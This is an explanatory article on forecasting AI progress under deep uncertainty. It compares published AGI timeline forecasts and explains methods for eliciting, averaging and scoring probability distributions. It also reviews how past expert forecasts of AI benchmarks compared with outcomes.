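# Judging and planning for AI progress under deep uncertainty

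## What deep uncertainty means and why AI progress is a case of it

An AI timeline is a person's belief about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Governments use timelines to decide how urgently to regulate, funders to decide what to pay for, and students to decide whether to start a long course of training. Well-informed people hold timelines that differ by decades, and nobody has found a way to show in advance which of them is right. Policy analysts call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. Well before the present AI boom, they were developing ways to plan under it for problems such as long-run environmental policy.

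Four forecasts from 2026 give an idea of how widely predictions differ. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people chosen for unusually accurate records on short-range questions). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the newest view of the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. The third forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and the fourth is the philosopher Toby Ord's own, from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In the table, a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and an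 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists: AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, on condition that it happens before 2100 |
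| Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| Users of Metaculus | "First general AI system", judged by a fixed set of tests | Median November 2030, in an undated listing |
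| Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, 2026 | Transformative AI: powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

Each of these forecasts concerns a different event, and some depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%. If one treats the panel's medians as a single person's belief, which is only roughly legitimate, the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s.

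The AI Futures dates are very new. Until November, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. He and his colleagues moved their dates earlier after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 at under 50%.

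The expert panel answered half a year before METR's estimate, so newer information may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Ord reproduces an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, also current in 2026, with a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is close to what the institute calls AGI.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

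AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The institute's definition is much stricter, as is the AI Futures Project's, "top-expert-dominating AI". The Metaculus question, according to Longterm Wiki, requires one system to pass a Turing test, show robotic skill and score highly on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of programming. That is less demanding than the institute's definition in most respects, but more demanding on robotics. Some forecasters give no definition. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that without a definition nobody can grade the prediction a year later.

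Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence". An older wording defined it as machines that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and a newer one defines it as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys also cover full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation instead of every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that a 2023 survey produced a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. (Language models drafted most of the review; the human authors directed it and checked the citations.) In the review, full automation includes economic deployment as well as capability, but the 69-year gap between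 two such similar-sounding events is also partly due to how people respond to wording.

The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Ord's definition in the table is looser.

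The dates for these events are not directly comparable, because some refer to what a system can do, some to its use across the economy and some to the resulting change in society. The lags between these can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter. Still, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

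Ord thinks the terms are useful despite their vagueness. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered it, but they were right to plan for it from the valley. The comparison implies that the terms become less useful as AI approaches the threshold, and Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* has already argued that current systems count as AGI.

### From risk to deep uncertainty

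In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, two words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Under risk, people know the odds or can measure them. For example, an insurer that covers ten thousand houses can count past fires and set a premium. Under uncertainty, a case is so unlike earlier ones that people have no group of similar cases to count.

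Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and other researchers at RAND later defined deep uncertainty in a way that is more useful for planning, because it covers disagreement as well as ignorance. Under their definition, uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that describes how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

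Deep uncertainty changes the analyst's question from which future is coming to which present actions would work well across many plausible futures (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006, *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*). Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can damage trust in experts when surprises are certain to come. These points apply to AI only if AI progress meets the definition of deep uncertainty.

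### Rival models of what drives progress

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model tied the arrival of advanced AI to when developers would have enough computing power to match estimates of the human brain's computation. Her median was about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, similar models with newer trend data give central estimates around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The pace of progress in his model depends heavily on how readily AI can replace human researchers. Economists who start from the history of electricity instead assume that adoption sets the pace.

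Even a very simple model leaves a lot of room. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published one for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Call *u* the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. The model assumes that *u* − 1, the extra speed, doubles at a fixed interval *d* until *u* reaches the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder. The waiting time is then

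*d* × log₂[(*u* at arrival − 1) / (*u* today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 at arrival. These put arrival 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, away, in spring 2028. But the inputs are guesses. A study by METR found a present speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 to spring 2030. Keeping the present speed-up at 2 but using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves it to late 2027.

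The group also extrapolated from the leading AI company's revenue and from METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate). All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

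Deep uncertainty about AI progress is not total ignorance. Sarma and colleagues argue that some inputs help predict it, because trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware and the relation between computing power and model performance has been fairly regular. Most of the dispute is about what those inputs imply about the events people care about. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. More data alone would probably not resolve their disagreements quickly.

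### A one-time event

Forecasters are usually judged on calibration, which means that events they give a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. An insurer can check a 5% estimate of fire risk by counting the houses that burned, but nobody can check a probability for AGI this way, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. Metaculus users as a group have a good record on short-range questions, but it may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Sarma and colleagues recount that superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months in structured discussion and still disagreed substantially about AI risks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

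People can state a probability even when there is no known frequency to base it on. Ord argues at length that nobody knows the date, yet gives a whole distribution for it. If a probability is simply a degree of belief, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty loses much of its force, because anyone who has to act is implicitly betting at some odds. That seems right for one person deciding alone. But the members of a ministry, or of a group of countries, can each have a coherent distribution without having a shared one, and they have no past cases to appeal to. The RAND definition covers that situation, and a person can accept it while also holding a personal distribution.

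### Disagreement about what matters

People who accept the same forecasts may still disagree about what to do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who place different weights on security risks and the benefits of innovation. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public. These answers mix beliefs about what will happen with judgements about what is good, and the survey can't separate the two.

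Values also affect the earlier choice of which event to forecast. Ord picked transformative AI because he wants to know how long plans and careers have to produce results before AI disrupts them. Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would watch for a narrower capability that could come years sooner, and a labour ministry would watch employment. So part of the disagreement over definitions is about what matters, and more precise definitions won't resolve that part.

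### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AI progress can influence the people who determine its speed, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Sarma and colleagues write that influential models of AI growth increasingly shape expectations and investment. If investors conclude from a model that AGI is near, they fund more chips and researchers, and AGI may come sooner. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people with a financial stake in AI could move prices on thinly traded prediction markets to influence what others believe about timelines.

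A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it and acted on it. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo's group has since published a plan for a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, and it gives that plan or something like it a 5–20% chance. If *AI 2027* helps bring about such a deal, its early date for superintelligence will be wrong.

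A made-up example shows how publishing a forecast can change the correct figure. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date would be 30% if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10 points in a published forecast attract enough investment to add 2 points. A published figure *p* is then correct only if *p* = 30 + 0.2*p*, which gives 37.5%. If publication instead leads to regulation that subtracts 2 points for every 10, the equation becomes *p* = 30 − 0.2*p*, and the correct figure is 25%. The forecaster therefore has to predict how people will react to the forecast as well as how the technology will develop. The AI Futures Project avoids having to predict deliberate slowdowns by forecasting only what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who needs to know what will actually happen must add a separate estimate of whether governments or companies will slow progress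 down.

It is hard to say how large these effects have been. Investors and forecasters react to the same new models, so a forecast may not have caused the investment that followed it. Export controls on chips are a more concrete case. Ord reports that when the White House drafted them, it considered the danger that they would push China to build its own chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines. If AI takes until 2035, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips, and the White House's focus on shorter timelines would have helped determine who leads when AI arrives.

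### What an expert can offer

An expert asked about AI progress can reply with a point forecast, a probability distribution or a set of scenarios.

A point forecast gives one date, which is easy to remember but leaves out the spread. Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, in which 2028 was the most likely single year but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. A minister who heard "four years" would probably take that to mean three to five. Ord also expects that when a named year passes without the predicted arrival, people will dismiss whoever named it.

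A probability distribution over possible dates includes both early and late cases, but it leaves out the reasoning behind them. Two people can draw the same curve for different reasons and would respond differently to the same news. The curve also doesn't show what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance gives a decision-maker little idea whether a given action would shift that chance.

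A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans. The OECD, among others, has published a set for AI. Scenarios describe the circumstances in which AI might arrive, which a date alone leaves out. In Ord's sketches, transformative AI in 2028 arrives under the same US president and probably from the same leading companies, while in 2035 it may come after a market crash, a war over Taiwan or double-digit unemployment. The two cases call for quite different preparations. A scenario by itself has no probability attached, but readers tend to assume one. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate an early arrival, and Kokotajlo's own median was already later than 2027 when he co-wrote it, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction.

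## Stating a belief about AI timelines as a probability distribution

A probability distribution spreads 100% of a person's belief over all the possible dates for an event, with a share for "never". In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argued that nearly everyone should hold "broad timelines", meaning a wide distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. People usually debate whether timelines are short or long, pick a side and celebrate when the news favours it.

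His argument starts from the fact that experts still disagree after sharing a lot of evidence. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses was almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who holds a narrow distribution around either view must think the other camp is very unlikely to have the better view. But when two people are equally well informed, each has the better view about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

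Ord adds that most of these experts are very unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra each gave a distribution for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord suspects that some of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. Under his own distribution, people who worry about AI are right to point out that it could transform the world within a few years, and people with more conservative views are also right to reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

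How much disagreement should widen a probability distribution depends on who counts as a peer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that most experts don't seem to have thought deeply about forecasting AGI, and gives this as a reason for the project to make its own forecast. This is a fair reason to discount survey respondents who have given the question little thought, but a much weaker reason to discount Erdil or Cotra, who have worked on it for years.

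### What a single year hides

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 for when AI will match top human experts. It peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. Ord divides the curve by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

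The curve has a long right tail, partly because AGI can't arrive in the past but can arrive very late. Another reason, according to the AI Futures Project, is that computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years. Suppose AGI turns out to need ten times more computing power than expected. If computing power quadruples every year, the extra wait is about 20 months. If it grows by only 30% a year, the wait is almost nine years. The same error in estimating what AGI requires therefore adds many more years late in the curve than early in it.

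A long right tail puts the median later than the peak, and the mean (the average date, weighted by probability) later still. Kokotajlo's mean depends on how late the last 24% falls. If arrivals within each of the three terms come halfway through on average, the mean is about 2036 when the later cases average 2055, and about 2047 when they average 2100. The peak and the median don't change. A distribution that gives some chance to "never" has no finite mean, which is a good reason to report medians and intervals.

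Confusing these numbers has led to bad reporting. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in the year they then thought most likely, not at their medians. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers later compared 2027 with a date from the group's new model, and the *Washington Post* compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so starting from 2027 exaggerated the change by about a year.

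The date from the new model was yet another kind of number, because the group produced it by setting every input to its median, which doesn't in general give the median date. Suppose AGI requires two successive stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, which suggests two years in total. But the chance that both stages take one year is 36%, so the median total is six years. People who imagine the future one typical step at a time can easily arrive at too early a date for the same reason.

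Ord's figures for Kokotajlo are also out of date, which shows why published distributions should be dated. By November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI of this kind would arrive before 2028.

### Building a distribution

Before choosing any numbers, a forecaster has to define the event precisely enough that two people could later agree on whether it had happened. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was too vague for that, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made it testable before giving it a probability of about 6%. In a survey from December 2024, AI researchers' median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour were still 56 years apart, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why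 the gap is so large.

The forecaster then needs a starting point that doesn't depend on this month's news. For an event that has never happened, one crude option is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* years of failed attempts, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of success within the next *m* years. AI research began as a field in 1956, so 70 years have passed without AGI. The chance for the next ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%, and the median is 71 years away. The rule assumes that AGI was as likely to arrive in 1960 as in 2026. Tom Davidson refined this approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, partly by counting growth in research effort and computing power as well as years. He estimated a chance of about 8% for AGI by 2036.

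The next step is to adjust for specific evidence, such as trends in computing power or in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Most of these adjustments currently make the forecast earlier. Forecasters should also allow for the chance that their model is wrong. The AI Futures Project's model gave 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, lowered these to 60% and 80% because its forecast seemed too confident. His colleague Eli Lifland had similarly moved the median of the group's previous model for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

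A planner can account for a possible deliberate slowdown with a weighted average. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

The forecaster can now write down the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, preferably starting with the outer two, because people who start from a central date tend to stay too close to it. It also helps to ask the question in reverse, by naming a year and asking for the probability of arrival by then. Someone whose median is 2035 should answer 50% for that year, but people often don't. According to the AI Futures Project, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

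A forecaster can check the percentiles with equivalent bets. The forecaster imagines two tickets for the same prize. One pays if AGI arrives by the stated 10th percentile, and the other pays if a blind draw from a bag of ten balls produces the single red one. Someone who prefers the second ticket thinks the chance of AGI by that date is below 10%, and should move the 10th percentile later. To check the whole 80% interval, the bag should hold eight red balls. The test works less well for AGI than for ordinary events because a prize may be worth much less in a world that AI has transformed, so the forecaster has to imagine a prize that is equally valuable whenever it comes.

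### Eliciting a distribution from a group

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the best-known method for groups, Delphi, at RAND in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity stops a senior or talkative member from dominating. But the answers usually move closer together, and it can be hard to tell whether the experts have learned something or just feel more comfortable giving an answer near the middle.

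The SHELF method, by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley at the University of Sheffield, relies on open discussion instead. The experts read the same file of evidence and practise on other questions. Each then privately gives a plausible range, a median and other percentiles. The facilitator plots a curve for each expert, and the group discusses why the curves differ. Finally, the group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The process also produces a record of the reasons behind the distribution. The result depends on the facilitator and on who takes part.

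The mathematician Roger Cooke weights experts by their performance on test questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or soon will. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for both the test questions and the questions of interest. If there are 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. An expert whose intervals miss ten of the 20 answers gets almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower intervals get more weight. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 earlier studies and found that these weights usually did better than equal weights on questions held back from the weighting.

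Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI timelines. An analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores or chip sales, but nobody knows whether skill at predicting those carries over to predicting AGI. AI forecasters have mostly chosen their weights by judgement. Epoch AI combined published timeline models, weighting each by how trustworthy its staff thought it was, and the AI Futures Project's authors each chose their own weights for their three methods.

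### Averaging several experts

Suppose three experts each divide 100% probability among four time windows for the arrival of AGI. A linear average adds the three probabilities for each window and divides by three. A logarithmic average multiplies the three probabilities for each window, takes the cube root, and rescales the four results so that they add up to 100%.

| | By 2030 | 2031–35 | 2036–45 | Later |
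|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Expert B | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Expert C | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Linear average | 25% | 20% | 23.3% | 31.7% |
| Logarithmic average | 19.6% | 22.4% | 25.7% | 32.3% |

The two results differ most for the earliest window, where the experts disagree most. There, the logarithmic calculation gives the cube root of 50 × 20 × 5, or 17.1, which becomes 19.6 after rescaling. Expert C's low figure pulls the result down a lot. If C had said 0%, the logarithmic average would be 0% whatever A and B said, while the linear average would still be 23.3%.

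Logarithmic averaging has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the three experts update on new evidence before or after averaging, as long as they agree on how strongly the evidence favours each window. Linear averaging lacks this property, but unlike logarithmic averaging, its result doesn't change slightly when someone merges two of the windows.

The better choice depends on why the experts disagree. A linear average works well when one of several rival models is probably right but nobody knows which. That describes AI timelines fairly well, and Ord writes that averaging the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil this way would be a reasonable approach. A linear average also keeps a substantial chance of early arrival even when only one expert thinks it likely, which matters to anyone preparing for the worst case.

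The table also shows how much a confident person should change her estimates. If A trusts her own view twice as much as each of the other two, giving it half the weight and theirs a quarter each, her chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 50% to about 31%, and her chance of arrival after 2045 rises from 15% to 27.5%. She ends up with a wide distribution even though she favors her own view.

### Why honest width scores best

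A scoring rule scores a forecast numerically once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and any other forecast has a negative score.

Suppose the true chance that AGI arrives within some window is 50%. A forecaster who says 90% scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 if AGI arrives and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it doesn't, for an average of −1.20. One who says 40% averages −0.71. The honest answer, 50%, averages −0.69, the highest possible. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*.

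Some simpler rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster earned points equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If an event had a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who said 60% would earn 0.52 points on average, while one who said it was certain would earn 0.60, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

The logarithmic score also penalizes distributions that are too wide. If the true chance of an event is 90%, a forecaster who says 50% to be safe scores −0.69 on average, while one who says 90% averages −0.33. The penalty for being too narrow has no limit, however, because a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

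Nobody can yet score a distribution for AGI, but forecasts of nearer events can be scored sooner. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that the speedup is now at least that large. If they are right, the model's score on that question is below −3.2. That would be some evidence that the distribution was too narrow, but not proof, since events correctly given a 4% chance still happen one time in 25.

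### Too wide to be useful?

Ord imagines a policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's distribution explained and replies that the experts have no idea, since AGI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this is a fairly good summary, though it understates how much information the distribution contains. His own 80% interval, 3 to 100 years, is much narrower than one based on ignorance, though it looks almost useless on its own. For the ignorance baseline, Laplace's rule applied to the 70 years of AI research so far gives an interval of 8 to 639 years.

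A wide distribution can also include the one fact someone needs to make a decision. Ord's gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, which is high for an event that could go very badly. He compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor could start planning an evacuation without knowing when the volcano will erupt.

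A distribution can also be too wide. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that if several forecasters are each well calibrated and disagree, a linear average of their forecasts is too spread out. The result matters less if the forecasters are overconfident, as people usually are in calibration studies, because averaging then corrects some of the error. But a forecaster with good evidence that others lack loses accuracy by widening their distribution to match. Zvi Mowshowitz expects rapid progress but plans for slower progress as well, rejecting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

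### Experts who share their sources

Averaging experts' forecasts reduces error when the experts make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same report, the average will contain that report's errors. If ten forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2).

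Recent AI forecasts have this problem, because several well-known forecasters besides Lifland and colleagues reconsidered their dates in response to METR's November report, which few of them could check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The forecasters who moved their dates together therefore provide much less confirmation than their number suggests.

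Grouping forecasters by their main source of evidence before averaging partly corrects for counting the same evidence several times. Suppose nine people who rely on one report give a 60% chance of early arrival, and a tenth, with separate data, gives 10%. A simple average gives 55%, while an average of the two sources gives 35%. Equal weight may be too much for the tenth person's data, but the analyst then has to judge the data rather than count forecasters. Ramez Naam, for example, uses different evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He draws on figures about how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI, and argues that it handles much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply. He can't test his argument at Anthropic, the company that METR studied, because it has not released comparable data.

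### Whether one distribution claims too much

Some philosophers and statisticians object that a single distribution is too precise. They argue that a person who says 25% is claiming that 24% and 26% are both wrong, and that no evidence about AGI could support that claim. They think a person with weak evidence should hold a set of distributions and report a lower and an upper probability, known as imprecise probabilities. Peter Walley set out this view in detail in a 1991 book. For the three experts in the table, the lower and upper probabilities of AGI by 2030 would be 5% and 50%.

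Such a range shows which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 30 if AGI arrives by 2030. It is worth taking if the chance of that is above 3.3%, so all three experts would take it. If it prevents a loss of only 10, the chance must be above 10%, so A and B would take it but C wouldn't. Someone using only the linear average of 25% would take the precaution in both cases and wouldn't see that the experts disagree about the second.

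However, a range may not determine what to do in the controversial case. It can also permit bad choices, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010. Suppose someone's probability for an event ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in the range, so the person may refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, but she can do that only if she knows the second is coming.

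A precise distribution seems better for one person who has to act, provided she treats the second digit as arbitrary. A committee whose members can't agree loses information if it publishes only the average, and would do better to publish the range as well. Lifland and colleagues did something close to this by giving their range of 35–65%. A decision that needs a probability above 30% is justified at any figure in that range, while one that needs 50% depends on whose estimate the reader believes.

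## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with outcomes

Many short-range forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes. The best-known earlier study of expert forecasting did not cover AI, but some of its findings recur in the AI results.

### Political experts and simple rules

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who analysed politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of future events. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rate staying within its recent range, rising above it or falling below it.

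The average expert was about as accurate as someone who gave each of three possible outcomes the same chance. Events that experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen. The experts beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing on each country, but specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than well-read experts from other fields. Crude rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue, beat most of the experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

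Tetlock also gave the experts a questionnaire about how they thought. Borrowing names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, he called those who explained most things by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas, and were less sure of any of them, "foxes". Foxes were clearly more accurate than hedgehogs, though still less accurate than the statistical models. Profession and political views made little difference. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field.

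Tetlock's questions favoured rules that predict more of the same, because most governments and growth rates don't change much within a few years. In AI, predicting no change is very different from predicting that the trend will continue.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. When the institute published the scores, it announced that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025.

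Four of the answers concerned AI test results. Three were results on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

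| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each group's figures as one person's forecasts, the average logarithmic score is −1.55 for the experts and −2.60 for the superforecasters. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored −0.69.

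Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors about AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes.

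Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. A typical score in that sample would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

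But as in Tetlock's earlier study, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

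The Institute also examined whether good short-range forecasters hold particular views about long-range risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate people had been the most worried about AI, for example, that would have been a reason to take the worry more seriously. As it is, people on either side of the argument about AI risk can't use these scores to show that their side forecasts better.

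### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that the best score on MATH in the first June was 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%, and the best score on MMLU was about 68%, against 57.1%. The forecasters had thought scores that high were very unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition benchmark, but slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

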